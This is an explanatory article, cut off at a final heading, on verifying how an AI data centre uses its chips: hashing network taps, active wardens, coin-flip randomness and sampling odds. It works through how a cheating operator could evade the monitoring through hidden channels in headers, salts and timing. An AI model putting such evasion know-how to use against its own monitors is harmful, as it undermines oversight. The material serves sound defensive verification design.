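# Verifying compute in an isolated AI data centre: evidence from the network edge and evidence from trusted hardware

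## What has to be verified, and where evidence can be taken

In compute verification, an outside party checks what the operator of an AI data centre has done with its chips. The idea comes from proposals for international agreements on AI, in which a state would accept limits on its own systems only if it could establish that its rivals kept to the same limits. Most proposals focus on chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms, and because developers need chips both for training (the long computation that produces a model) and for inference (running the finished model to answer requests). Verification is difficult because permitted and forbidden work use the same machines, and the data that would distinguish them are among the operator's most valuable secrets.

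Suppose an operator uses a site with 100,000 GPUs, the processors on which most large AI models run, to serve a language model to paying customers. An agreement between two rival states allows the site to run only models that the operator has declared, and forbids undeclared training. The case is invented, but Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed the monitoring equipment in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* for a site of this size.

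The operator in such a case is the prover and the outside party is the verifier. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) borrows these terms from computer security. The verifier trusts neither the prover nor the prover's hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Naci Cankaya, 2026) makes the worst-case assumption that each party is a government acting together with all its domestic companies.

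The verifier fears hidden work. The operator might hide the training of a new model behind ordinary customer traffic, or might use a declared model for a forbidden purpose, which Cankaya's system overview treats as the hardest violation to defend against. The prover fears theft of the model's weights (the numbers set by training), code, training data and customers' conversations. If the prover simply handed over evidence detailed enough to rule out hidden work, it would expose the material it wants to protect. Harack, Trager and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*.

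### Four questions

Suppose the operator declares that in June all 100,000 GPUs served model M to customers. Baker and colleagues divide the checking of such declarations into four subgoals, which amount to the following questions:

1. Is the claim true? Did model M, and not some other model, produce the outputs that the prover attributes to it?
2. Is the list of claims complete, or did the same GPUs also do work that appears nowhere on it?
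3. Is the declared work allowed?
4. Are there sites that the prover has not declared at all?

The second is largely arithmetic. In a 30-day month, 100,000 GPUs supply 72 million GPU-hours. If the declared work accounts for 70 million, the remaining 2 million would keep about 2,800 GPUs busy all month. Baker and colleagues count the use of thousands of chips over several months as large-scale, so even a gap of under 3 per cent is a concern if it recurs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this method compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the register, and the prover then argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

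A true and complete list can still describe a breach. Baker and colleagues give the example of an operator who openly declares a deployment that lacks a required approval and hopes that nobody notices. Settling the third question therefore takes tests of the model and its data against the rules, and somebody must first have written rules precise enough to test. A prover bent on cheating will presumably attack whichever question the verifier checks worst, so a regime is about as strong as its weakest answer. (Baker and colleagues note an exception, where the prover spreads small violations over several questions and each stays below notice.)

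No instrument in a monitored building can help answer the fourth question. Cankaya and colleagues put undeclared sites "fully outside" the scope of their design. Critics reply that if a government and its companies can assemble a data centre without the verifier knowing, monitoring declared sites is not worth much until the two sides have a chip-tracking system that both trust. The design's proponents concede that it depends on such a system, but treat this as more a political problem than a technical one.

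The figures partly support the critics. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites work by the research group Epoch AI, which identified the facilities housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI searched only for large facilities, so a fuller search would find more. But it could trace only 15.7 million chips to an owning company, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that between hundreds of thousands and millions have no known owner. They put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 GPUs, so satellites might well miss a hidden site a twentieth the size of the example.

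Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory onwards to searching for secret data centres, because few firms make the chips and the data centres may be hard to spot. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if tracking works, the search for hidden capacity is necessary only once, when the agreement begins.

The objection only partly undermines evidence gathered at a declared site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that, under most plausible agreements, the monitored chips would include those in all of the largest data centres, so a violator would have to use small ones. This is a real handicap today, but it will shrink, and the objection will gain force, if the amount of computing that a dangerous capability requires falls over time.

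### The path of one request

A customer of the example site types a question into a web page. The browser encrypts it with TLS, the protocol that usually encrypts internet connections. At the start of the connection, the two ends agree on a session key, a temporary key used only for that connection. Anyone who copies the traffic in transit but doesn't have the key gets only unreadable ciphertext.

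The encrypted question crosses the internet and reaches the operator's backbone router at the network edge, the handful of links that carry all traffic between the data centre and the outside world. Engineers call this north-south traffic. In the common arrangement described by Cankaya and colleagues, a gateway behind the router decrypts the question and passes it into the building's internal network. That network delivers it to a server in one of the site's pods. A pod is a group of racks that works as one unit and usually holds hundreds or thousands of AI chips.

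The server splits the text into tokens, the word fragments a language model operates on, and passes them to its GPUs, which have already loaded the model's weights into memory over the storage network. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so several share it and exchange intermediate results over a fast chip-to-chip network. Traffic between machines inside the building is internal traffic, which engineers call east-west traffic. The reply returns by the same route. It often leaves one token at a time, each in about 200 bytes of packaging, and the gateway encrypts it again before sending it out.

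A verifier could take evidence at five points along this path.

| Point | What passes or sits there | What evidence from there can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Network edge | Requests, replies and all other traffic with the outside | Work whose results stay in the building |
| Storage network | Model files, training data, saved states of a training run | What the GPUs did with the files after loading them |
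| Chip-to-chip network | Intermediate results that GPUs send one another | Work that fits on a single chip |
| Memory | The model and data that a machine holds at one moment | Whatever happened between two checks |
| Chip | The chip's identity and the software loaded on it | Deception by the chip's maker, or by an operator who has tampered with it |

On all three kinds of network, the evidence is collected by a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a link. The prover would never let readable copies leave the site, so the tap sends the verifier only hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, computed so that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same fingerprint. A timestamped hash serves as a commitment because, once the verifier holds it, the prover can no longer alter the data behind it without detection. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a commitment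 as a lock on a large piece of data that the prover can later open at chosen positions. The prover keeps the original data, here called the record, and must produce it when the verifier issues a challenge.

Evidence can also come from the chip. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a part of a processor that keeps code and data secret even from the person who runs the machine, and confidential computing means running work inside TEEs. Attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, about its identity and the software loaded on it. The talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* gives the example of a GPU that can prove to a third party that it is a real NVIDIA chip with the latest security updates. This evidence is taken closest to the computation, but it depends on trusting the hardware under suspicion, whereas taps treat that hardware as a black box.

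Edge evidence also requires the site to be isolated, meaning that every working link out of the building is monitored and the GPUs can reach the outside world only through the taps. Cameras, guards and sensors have to secure this isolation. Cankaya's system overview calls for continuous monitoring of the people who enter and the devices they touch, of radio and acoustic signals from the servers, of the taps' own cabling and of the outer perimeter. If even one fibre were unmonitored, every hash from the edge would still match its record, but the verifier could not rely on anything it inferred from those matches. Even when isolation holds, a tap at the edge does not directly prevent covert work, as Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge. Its purpose is to stop the results from getting out.

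### A cheat who cannot afford exposure

None of these instruments is perfect, and they would be a poor defence against an enemy who attacks regardless of consequences. But a state that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its benefits has reason to avoid being caught. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* formally models this kind of opponent. Earlier work in cryptography had mostly assumed either a party that follows the protocol while trying to learn more than it should, or a party that will do anything. A covert adversary lies between the two, willing to cheat but anxious to avoid detection.

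The definition uses a number ε, greater than 0 and at most 1, called the deterrence factor. A protocol meets the definition if the honest parties detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε. In Aumann and Lindell's simplest protocol, one party prepares two copies of an encoded computation and the other opens one at random to inspect it, which gives ε = 1/2. Preparing ten copies and opening nine gives ε = 9/10. Cheating may still succeed on a given occasion, but the definition guarantees a known risk of exposure, and meeting it takes far fewer resources than complete security.

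Cankaya's system overview carries the idea over to AI agreements as a rule of thumb. Let *p* be the chance of detection, *C* the cost to the cheat of exposure and *G* the expected gain. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If the operator of the example site would gain 10 units from a hidden training run and lose 100 if exposed, any detection probability *p* above one in ten is enough to deter it. Longer violations are more likely to be detected. If each day carries an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, a 60-day run has about a 95 per cent chance of being detected.

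However, that calculation relies heavily on independence. The system overview warns that a prover can rehearse an attack in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment, and a trick that fools the equipment on the first day will probably fool it on the sixtieth. *C* is also uncertain. A hash that fails to match may indicate a violation, a software fault or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray, and a cheat who can plausibly blame a malfunction loses less by being caught. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure of escalating disclosure that ends by finding either error or malice. A government that expects a decisive advantage from one secret model may have a *G* too large for any penalty to deter it. The calculation also does not apply to a state that breaks the agreement openly.

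### How the main reports set out the options

Baker and colleagues organise the possible methods into six layers. Each layer is a set of similar methods that covers all four questions, so it could in principle verify an agreement alone, and the others provide redundancy. One layer consists of security features built into AI chips. Two use separate devices, network taps in one and analogue sensors of power draw and similar signals in the other, combined with re-running sampled work on machines that the verifier trusts. The remaining three depend on people, through whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

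Baker and colleagues expect that a determined prover could get around the chip-based and device-based layers until much more research is done, and that the strongest network taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chips. The layers that depend on people could start soonest, since they need little new technology. They rely on the difficulty of keeping a large staff silent. The published credits for Google's Gemini models, for example, list 1,254 contributors. These layers become weaker as AI takes over more of the work, and a small, well-vetted team could evade them even now.

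Scher and Thiergart start from policy goals. They ask how a verifier could locate AI chips, establish that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that the results of a model's safety tests are authentic. Where the technology has gaps, they often propose physical access instead. If the host state allows it, inspectors can enter a data centre, count chips and install cameras, which can replace much of the equipment that has not yet been developed.

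Harack and colleagues address the choice between chip and network most directly. They describe two ways to prove that computations followed the rules without disclosing the data. The first uses the confidential-computing features of existing AI chips to produce commitments to the data, and the second uses new network hardware to commit to all traffic. In both, the prover later opens the committed data inside a neutral data centre that both sides have inspected, and only the result of the check comes out. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. They estimate that adding new mechanisms to AI chips would take several years of redesign and replacement, while devices outside the chip might be ready after as little as several months of focused work.

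## Hashing all traffic at the network edge

Cankaya and colleagues first published their design for monitoring the network edge in April 2026. All traffic in and out of the site passes through a box that they call a Secure Gateway Device. The box usually stands just behind the gateway that decrypts customers' requests, so it handles readable data. (If traffic is still encrypted at that point, the box hashes the ciphertext and the prover has to keep the session keys too.)

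Data crosses a network in packets. The content of a packet is its payload. In front of the payload are headers, which hold addresses, sequence numbers and other delivery details. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The box intercepts every packet in both directions. Before passing it on, the box rewrites the free header fields and evens out the timing, so that neither can carry a hidden message.
2. Simple circuits read the headers to find where the payload begins. They do not interpret the payload.
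3. A hash processor collects the payloads of an agreed number of packets, called a window here, and computes one hash over all of them.
4. The box sends the hash to the verifier over a separate fibre. Nothing else leaves by that route, and the prover receives a copy.
5. Both parties note the time at which the hash arrives, and both store it.
6. The prover keeps the payloads for as long as the agreement requires.
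7. At any later date the verifier can pick stored hashes and challenge the prover to produce the matching records for a sealed auditing environment.

An earlier version of the procedure had the tap timestamp and sign each hash. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* drops the tap's timestamps, because a dishonest tap could hide information in the last digits of a very precise timestamp and nobody could check those digits. Two clocks outside the tap are enough, since both parties receive the hash at practically the same moment.

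The box leaves headers out of the hash because the prover may be unable to reproduce them exactly, and changing even one bit of the input changes the hash completely. Headers contain numbers that networking software generates at random for security, and operators seldom keep these numbers. A prover who had lost one would fail the challenge despite having done nothing wrong. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests either hashing only the payloads or storing all the headers as well, and estimates that storing the headers would roughly triple the storage needed.

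Payloads pose a milder version of the same problem. An operating system may split the same stream of data into packets differently from run to run, so the same answer sent twice can produce different hashes. The prover can either store the packets exactly as they left or use networking software that always splits the stream in the same way. The system overview reports that such software has worked across several machines, in research that was still unpublished. *Network Traffic Hashing* (2026), lab notes from the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, treats the exact definition of what to hash as the most important open question.

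### From a hash back to a conversation

Cankaya and colleagues illustrate the prover's bookkeeping with a window of 150 Ethernet frames, which are packets in the form they take on the link. Two customers send prompts. The first answer is 120 tokens long and the second 70, and each token leaves in its own packet. If the answers leave one after the other, the windows fill up like this:

| Hash | Packets | Content |
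|---|---|---|
| First | 1–120 | The whole of answer 1 |
| First | 121–150 | Tokens 1–30 of answer 2 |
| Second | 151–190 | Tokens 31–70 of answer 2 |
| Second | 191–300 | The next 110 packets sent |

When the verifier challenges the first hash, the prover looks it up and supplies both prompts, both answers and a note of which tokens fall inside the window. The prover must also supply the packaging around each token, since the tap hashed that too. The auditing environment can then rebuild the 150 payloads, hash them and compare the result with the stored value. It needs both prompts because it may also re-run the model to check whether they produce those answers.

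On a busy link, packets from different answers would be mixed together. Cankaya says a model usually takes 10 to 100 milliseconds per token, whereas the example site at full load would send 150 one-token packets in under a millionth of a second. A window over the combined traffic would therefore hold one token from each of about 150 conversations, and the prover would have to produce all of them to answer one challenge. The tap could avoid this by filling a separate window for each connection, which it can identify from the headers, but it would need more memory and more complicated logic.

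The window size is a compromise. With one packet per window, the verifier has to store an enormous number of hashes, but each challenge exposes very little data and takes little work to check. With a month-long window, the verifier stores only one hash for the month, but checking it means repeating a month of computing.

A hash tree lets the verifier store a single hash and still check packets individually. The tap hashes each packet separately, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains for the verifier to store. To open one packet out of a million, the prover supplies that packet and about 20 intermediate hashes. *Fides*, an open-source software testbed for this kind of verification, commits to its records in this way.

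The verifier also cannot tell from the hashes what kind of data they cover, such as a chat or a file download, and a window can begin or end partway through either. Without more information, it would have to challenge long runs of hashes and hope they contained complete files. In the system overview, the prover can therefore supply a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which object. The public version has only coarse labels, for instance marking one range of hashes as an answer to a prompt and the next as a file download. A private version, which stays on the site for use in audits, can contain the tokens themselves and supporting evidence, such as a compressed sample of the model's intermediate results.

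The verifier can check any label in the manifest by opening the record it describes, so it doesn't have to trust the manifest. A dishonest prover could still divert the verifier's attention from a suspicious transfer by labelling it as routine. The verifier should therefore use the labels to choose some of its challenges and draw the rest at random from all hashes, including any that the manifest leaves out.

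### How much data, and what it costs

Cankaya and colleagues calculate the storage for a site of 100,000 GPUs of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, on deliberately unfavourable assumptions. Every GPU works at full speed all year, every token travels alone in a packet with about 200 bytes of packaging, and the tap computes a 32-byte hash for each packet. (A petabyte, PB, is a million gigabytes.)

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
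|---|---|---|
| Tokens sent | 100,000 GPUs × 2,000 tokens a second | 200 million a second |
| Outgoing traffic | 200 million × 200 bytes | 40 GB a second |
| Hashes, kept by the verifier | 200 million × 32 bytes, for a year | 200 PB a year |
| Records, kept by the prover | 40 GB a second, for a year | 1,260 PB a year |

Prompts add little data, since each arrives as one object and its tokens aren't packaged separately. The records would fill 45,000 drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 per drive, they would cost about €22.5 million, which is under 1 per cent of the cost of such a site. This pays for only one copy, and a prover who fails a challenge whenever a record is missing would probably want two.

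Real volumes of text should be far smaller, because nearly all of the 1,260 PB is packaging that software can rebuild from the tokens. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) takes 2 bytes per token as a reasonable compressed size, which would shrink the year's records to about 13 PB. Using windows of 100 packets would cut the hashes from 200 PB to 2 PB. Actual volumes would be lower still, because no site runs at full load all year. However, GPUs have become faster, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite measurements of up to about 10,000 tokens a second per GPU for one large model, five times the rate in the table. At that rate, the compressed records would still come to only about 63 PB.

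Some operators will face legal or commercial obstacles to storage. Cankaya notes that many privacy-focused AI services protect customers by logging nothing and erasing data immediately. Such a service could not keep a year of conversations without breaking its privacy promise.

The hashing itself needs only cheap hardware. The design uses field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. An FPGA can hash without running any software that an attacker could exploit, and a saboteur at the chip factory cannot know in advance which circuit it will hold. One published circuit for SHA-3, a standard hash function, processes about 34 gigabits (Gb) a second. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that twelve copies running in parallel would handle about 410 Gb a second and take up roughly 13 per cent of a mid-range FPGA that costs about $4,000. The example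 site's 40 GB a second is 320 Gb a second, so in principle one such chip could hash everything the site sends.

Cankaya prices the taps for a site twice as large, with 200,000 GPUs. Customer traffic there comes to about 600 Gb a second. The estimate allows for 100 times as much, because nobody outside the industry knows how much other traffic, such as remote logins, diagnostics and file transfers, crosses the edge of an AI data centre. The parts would be about 150 FPGAs at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, for a total of $885,000. Epoch AI puts the cost of xAI's Colossus 1, a site of that size, at $9.3 billion, so the taps would cost about 0.01 per cent as much as the site. The $885,000 excludes engineering work and the physical security that stops anyone from running a cable around the taps.

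This hundredfold margin does not extend to storage. If traffic really were 100 times larger and the prover had to keep all of it, a year's records would fill more than 8 million drives and cost about €4 billion, roughly half the price of the site. Much of the extra traffic would presumably consist of files that the prover keeps anyway or sends many times over, and it would need only one copy of each. But the claim that edge monitoring costs almost nothing depends on what kind of traffic crosses the edge, and Cankaya lists this among the facts that still have to be measured. (The agreement between the two estimates of customer traffic is no independent confirmation, because both start from the throughput that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its own servers.)

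### Stock exchanges, and the first tests

Financial markets already use similar equipment. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, installed 60 FPGA-based devices from Arista Networks to copy, timestamp and store the traffic on its trading network. European market rules known as MiFID II require firms to keep such timestamped evidence. The setting is adversarial because some traders try to hide what they do. In 2013 an American regulator ordered Panther Energy Trading and its owner to pay $2.8 million for spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them. Cankaya and colleagues conclude from these markets that commercial taps can capture everything on links of 10 to 400 Gb a second, to a standard that holds up in legal disputes.

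The precedent is good evidence about speed and completeness but much weaker evidence about trust. An exchange owns its taps, keeps the data in readable form and answers to a regulator with legal authority over everyone involved. None of that holds between two rival states. Devices for secret government networks come closer to the protection needed. The German company Infodas makes an FPGA network card approved for NATO SECRET traffic, but here too only one side has to trust it.

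The April paper described a design that had not been built, and Cankaya and colleagues say it still needs empirical validation. They had simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits a second, about 8,000 times too slow for the example site. Engineers have since tested parts of the idea on hardware. In July 2026 Sarbakysh and Moskvin listed two prototype network taps, one by Ulyssean in 2025 and one by Amodo Design in 2026.

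Amodo Design has published the most informative measurements. Its engineers sent traffic between two servers over a 400 Gb link. The receiving server, which had an ordinary 32-core processor, stripped the headers and hashed each payload as it arrived. Stripping the headers added almost no overhead. Two of the hashing algorithms kept pace with the link when packets were 1,500 bytes or larger, but none did with packets of 64, 128 or 512 bytes. A packet carrying one token is a little over 200 bytes, so either the operator has to put several tokens in each packet or the tap needs faster hardware. The engineers also tried a specialised network processor, which reached at most 162 Gb a second. Amodo Design lists an FPGA prototype as future work.

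The two algorithms that kept pace, AES-GMAC and SipHash, are both keyed, so only someone who holds a secret key can compute the hash. Amodo Design sees this as an advantage, since a valid hash must then have come from the verifier's device. But if only the verifier has the key, the prover cannot recompute the hashes to check that they contain no other information. If the prover has the key too, the hashes lose much of their value as commitments, because neither algorithm is designed to resist forgery by someone who knows the key. The one unkeyed algorithm in the live tests, BLAKE3, kept pace only when packets were 9,000 bytes.

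The tests also show that 64-bit hashes are too short. At 200 million packets a second, two different packets would share a hash by accident within about half a minute. Amodo Design therefore sets a minimum of 128 bits, at which an accidental match would take thousands of years. That length does not protect against a prover who deliberately searches for a match in order to send one record and later show another. A chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second, the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware, could be expected to find two matching 128-bit hashes in a day or two. The 256-bit hashes in the April design make such a search infeasible.

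Larger trials have begun. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a pilot that combines network taps with re-running sampled work on a rack of NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on H100 servers in which a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Neither has yet produced a published test of the complete gateway, with FPGA hashing, header rewriting and checks by both sides, so its cost and performance figures are still estimates.

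### Guessing what lies behind a hash

A hash function can't be run backwards, but anyone can check a guess at the input by hashing it and comparing the results. Suppose each window holds a single token in a standard wrapper, and the model has a typical vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The verifier could hash every possible packet in advance, look up each hash as it arrives and read every conversation on the site.

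Cankaya and colleagues work out how many tokens a window needs before this fails. They give the attacker one chip with the speed of Bitcoin-mining hardware, 200 trillion hashes a second, which makes 5.2 × 10²⁰ guesses in a month. A sequence of *n* tokens has 200,000ⁿ possible values. The attacker can try them all if

200,000ⁿ ≤ 5.2 × 10²⁰, that is, if *n* ≤ log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(200,000) ≈ 3.9.

With a thousand chips, the limit rises only to about 4.5. But real text is more predictable than a random string of tokens. If only the 1,000 most likely tokens are worth trying at each position, the base of the logarithm falls to 1,000 and the limit rises to about 7. The paper therefore suggests putting at least 10 tokens in each packet, so customers would see text appear at least 10 tokens at a time.

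Ten packets per window is probably too few. A thousand candidates per position is a high estimate for ordinary prose, where a handful of continuations are often far likelier than the rest. If only ten candidates were worth trying, the same number of guesses would cover about 20 tokens, although the attacker would also need computing power to work out which ten. A larger window is safer and has no downside for customers. With 100 packets in each window, blind guessing is infeasible even at one token per packet.

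No window is large enough to hide text that the verifier already has. A verifier with a stolen copy of a document could hash it piece by piece and look for matches, which would show whether and when the document crossed the edge. The packaging around the text currently gives some protection because it includes details the verifier may not know, such as the time of the response, but operators may one day drop these details to save storage.

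The standard remedy in cryptography is a salt, a random number that the tap would hash together with the data and the prover would store with the record. An attacker then has to guess the salt as well, which is infeasible if it is long enough. A salt chosen by the verifier gives no protection against the verifier, but if the prover's machines choose it freely, they can use it to signal out of the building. A machine could try one salt after another until the hash began with the bits it wanted to send, and the prover's staff outside could read the message from their copy of the hashes. Sending 20 bits in one hash would take about a million attempts.

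Cankaya and colleagues face a similar problem with the random numbers that the box writes into headers, and they solve it with two devices on the site, one supplied by each party. Each device commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and the box combines them, so neither party can control the result. The same method would work for a salt. The verifier's device would hold the salt, but the verifier would not learn it as long as the device had no way to send it out.

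### Letting the prover check every hash

That proviso applies to the whole tap. The hash processor belongs to the verifier, but it sits inside the prover's building and reads customers' conversations. A malicious processor could send stolen text in place of hashes, and both would look like random bits to an observer. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* revisits an earlier design that needed a tap both parties trusted. Rival states can hardly establish such trust in a chip, so the later design does not require it.

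The central component is a passive optical splitter. The simplest kind is two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It has no electronics or programmable parts, and inspectors from both sides can examine it under a microscope. A splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes gives the prover an exact copy of what the verifier receives. The prover already has the traffic, so it computes the same hashes on its own machines and compares them with the copy, where any stolen text would show up as a mismatch.

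A subtler processor could send only correct hashes but vary their order, their timing or the fine shape of the light pulses. Cankaya and colleagues would fix the order to match the traffic and deliver the hashes in batches at set intervals. They would also pass the stream through a device belonging to the prover, which resends the hashes on its own schedule. That device could alter the hashes, so a second splitter behind it returns a copy to the verifier's processor, which can confirm that nothing has changed. Splitters on the main link, before and after the box, likewise let the prover check that the box is not tampering with the content of customers' traffic.

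Each side thus relies only on its own chips and on pieces of glass that both have inspected. The splitter alone makes theft visible but does not stop it, because the verifier receives the light at the same moment as the prover. Visibility is enough to deter a verifier who fears exposure. Deliberate errors are harder to deal with, because a tap can leak a little information by occasionally sending a wrong hash, which can be passed off as a fault. The system overview proposes that the parties agree in advance on a tolerable rate of faults, above which an investigation begins. It leaves open how either side's processor could raise the alarm over a channel that the other side could neither block nor misuse.

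### How many records to open

The verifier cannot check 6.3 quadrillion packets a year, nor does it need to. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the records is false, in the sense that the prover's account of them would not survive a check. A record picked at random is sound with probability 1 − *p*. If the verifier picks *k* records independently, all of them are sound with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

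1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

With *p* = 0.1 per cent and *k* = 3,200, the figures that Cankaya and colleagues use, the chance that every pick is sound is 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04, and the verifier catches the prover with a probability of about 96 per cent. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a site ten times as large needs no more checks for the same fraction. The system overview gives further values:

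| Records opened | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | nearly 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

If a fraction *p* of the records are false, the verifier has to check about 3/*p* records to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. This holds only if the prover cannot predict which records will be checked and every check of a false record exposes it. If checks expose only half of the false records examined, the verifier has to check twice as many records.

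Even a small fraction of the traffic can conceal a serious violation. Suppose the prover exports a secretly trained 1-terabyte model once in the year, in ordinary 1,500-byte packets. That takes about 670 million packets, roughly one in ten million of the year's traffic. With one hash per packet, 3,200 challenges spread evenly over the year would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of hitting at least one of those packets.

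The manifest improves these odds. If the prover labels the export as a file transfer, it falls into a category that the verifier can sample much more heavily than chat. If the prover disguises it as chat, each one-token packet can carry no more than about 18 bits, so the export takes about 450 billion packets. The same 3,200 challenges would then have about a 20 per cent chance of catching it, and 42,000 would have a 95 per cent chance. But no practical number of random checks is likely to find a single forbidden conversation.

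Sampling tests only the traffic that crossed the tap. Cankaya and colleagues use successful challenges to account for the site's compute, but this rules out hidden work only to the extent that confirmed work fills the site's capacity. If customers keep the example site 60 per cent busy, 40,000 GPUs' worth of computing remains unexplained even if every record is true. The prover could use that capacity to train a model and keep it on the site's own disks. No packets would leave the site, so the verifier would have no hash to challenge.

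## Hidden messages through the tapped link and around it

A hash taken at the network edge commits the prover to a packet's payload, but not to the numbers in its header, the time between packets or the order in which packets leave. It also does not cover radio signals that pass through the wall. Any of these can serve as a covert channel, a way of passing information that the monitoring does not record or cannot explain. With a fast enough covert channel, the operator of the example site could answer every challenge correctly and still export the results of undeclared work.

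Cankaya and colleagues try to estimate how many bits per second each channel can carry and to bring that rate below what a cheater would need, because they think trying to block every bit is probably futile. Sending out a 1-terabyte model, which is 8 trillion bits, would take a little over two hours at 1 Gbit/s, about three months at 1 Mbit/s and about 250 years at 1 kbit/s.

These estimates concern outgoing messages. Incoming messages are much harder to stop, because prompts are free text and anyone can hide instructions in them. Cankaya and colleagues set no limit on incoming messages, so a verifier has to assume that the prover can send hidden instructions to the machines inside.

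### Header fields and the active warden

The sender can choose some header fields freely. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks a source port, a number that shows where replies should go. If an outside customer can pick one of two ports, each new connection carries one hidden bit, or about 10 megabytes a day at 1,000 connections a second. Machines inside the site that open outgoing connections typically have about 28,000 ports to choose from, so each connection can carry nearly 15 bits.

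Fields that appear in every packet can leak more data. Xing, Kang and Chen, in *NetWarden* (2020), measured hidden capacities of up to 16 bits per packet. At the example site's full load of 200 million packets a second, a field with that capacity could carry 3.2 Gbit/s, enough to leak a 1-terabyte model in 42 minutes.

The defence is an active warden, a device on the link that rewrites the free fields as packets pass through. The name comes from Gustavus Simmons's puzzle about two prisoners who plan an escape in letters that the warden reads; an active warden also alters the letters.

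The warden can set optional and unused fields to zero or another agreed value. Other fields keep the connection working, so the warden has to remember how it changed them. TCP, the protocol that carries most data-centre traffic, numbers the bytes it sends, starting from a random number. Suppose a server starts at 1,000,000 and the warden substitutes 7,500,000. The warden records the difference of 6,500,000, adds it to every later outgoing sequence number, and subtracts it from every incoming acknowledgement. The connection works as before, but the server's choice of starting number never reaches the outside.

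The warden keeps these notes in connection tables. Cankaya and colleagues use one table for connections opened from outside and another for those opened from inside. In both cases, the warden replaces the source port chosen by the side that opened the connection, and restores the original port in the replies. It also checks that the other side replies from the port the request was sent to, because otherwise the answering machine could signal through its choice of port.

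Each connection takes about 200 bytes in the tables. Xing and Kang's team ran their warden on a commercial network switch, where it handled 200,000 connections at nearly 100 Gb/s per port and delayed packets by at most about 100 nanoseconds. Cankaya and colleagues expect only around 1,000 simultaneous connections, which seems plausible if the gateway combines many customers' traffic into a few connections. If every conversation had its own connection, the example site would need 2 to 20 million at full load, since a model produces 10 to 100 tokens a second for each customer. One switch could not hold that many, so the design allows for splitting the work among smaller wardens, perhaps one per pod.

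In the switch tests, the warden eliminated the hidden channels in three kinds of header field. It only reduced the channel in a fourth, the field in which a receiver reports how much more data it has room for, from 16 bits per packet to about 2. The warden cannot set this field to a constant because its value changes unpredictably in normal use. At the example site, 2 bits per packet would amount to 400 Mbit/s. A warden there would have to take over the field completely, for instance by receiving the data itself and reporting its own free space.

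Xing and colleagues also assume that everyone trusts the warden. Rival states do not, and their distrust matters most for the random numbers the warden writes into the headers.

### Random numbers that neither side chooses

The warden could avoid random numbers by following a fixed rule, such as counting upwards. Both parties could then check every header afterwards. But internet protocols use unpredictable numbers because an outsider who can guess the next sequence number may be able to hijack a customer's connection.

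If the prover supplied the random numbers, the warden would be writing the prover's hidden messages for it. If the verifier supplied them, its equipment could copy stolen text into the headers, and the verifier's agents could read it anywhere along the packets' route. Cankaya and colleagues therefore give the job to the pair of devices on the site, one from each party, which run what cryptographers call a coin-flip protocol:

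1. The prover's device and the verifier's device each draw a list of random numbers.
2. Each device commits to its list by sending the other a hash of it.
3. Once both hashes have arrived, both devices reveal their lists, and each checks the other's list against the hash.
4. The devices combine the lists bit by bit with the XOR operation, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match.

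If the prover draws 1011 and the verifier draws 0110, the result is 1101. The result is random as long as at least one side draws at random. Without the commitment, the side that revealed second could look at the first list and pick numbers that produced the result it wanted. The lists also have to be long or contain extra random padding, because a port number has only 65,536 possible values and a device could find a single one from its hash by trying them all.

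A small loophole remains because the side that reveals second knows the result slightly earlier and could fake a fault to get a new draw. Choosing between two draws gives it one bit of influence. The loophole is hardly worth using if each draw covers many thousands of numbers and both sides log every failed draw.

The devices do all this in advance, so no packet has to wait for it. The warden then uses the numbers in strict order, and both sides watch the outgoing headers through optical splitters to confirm that it used the right ones.

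### Timing, order and staged failures

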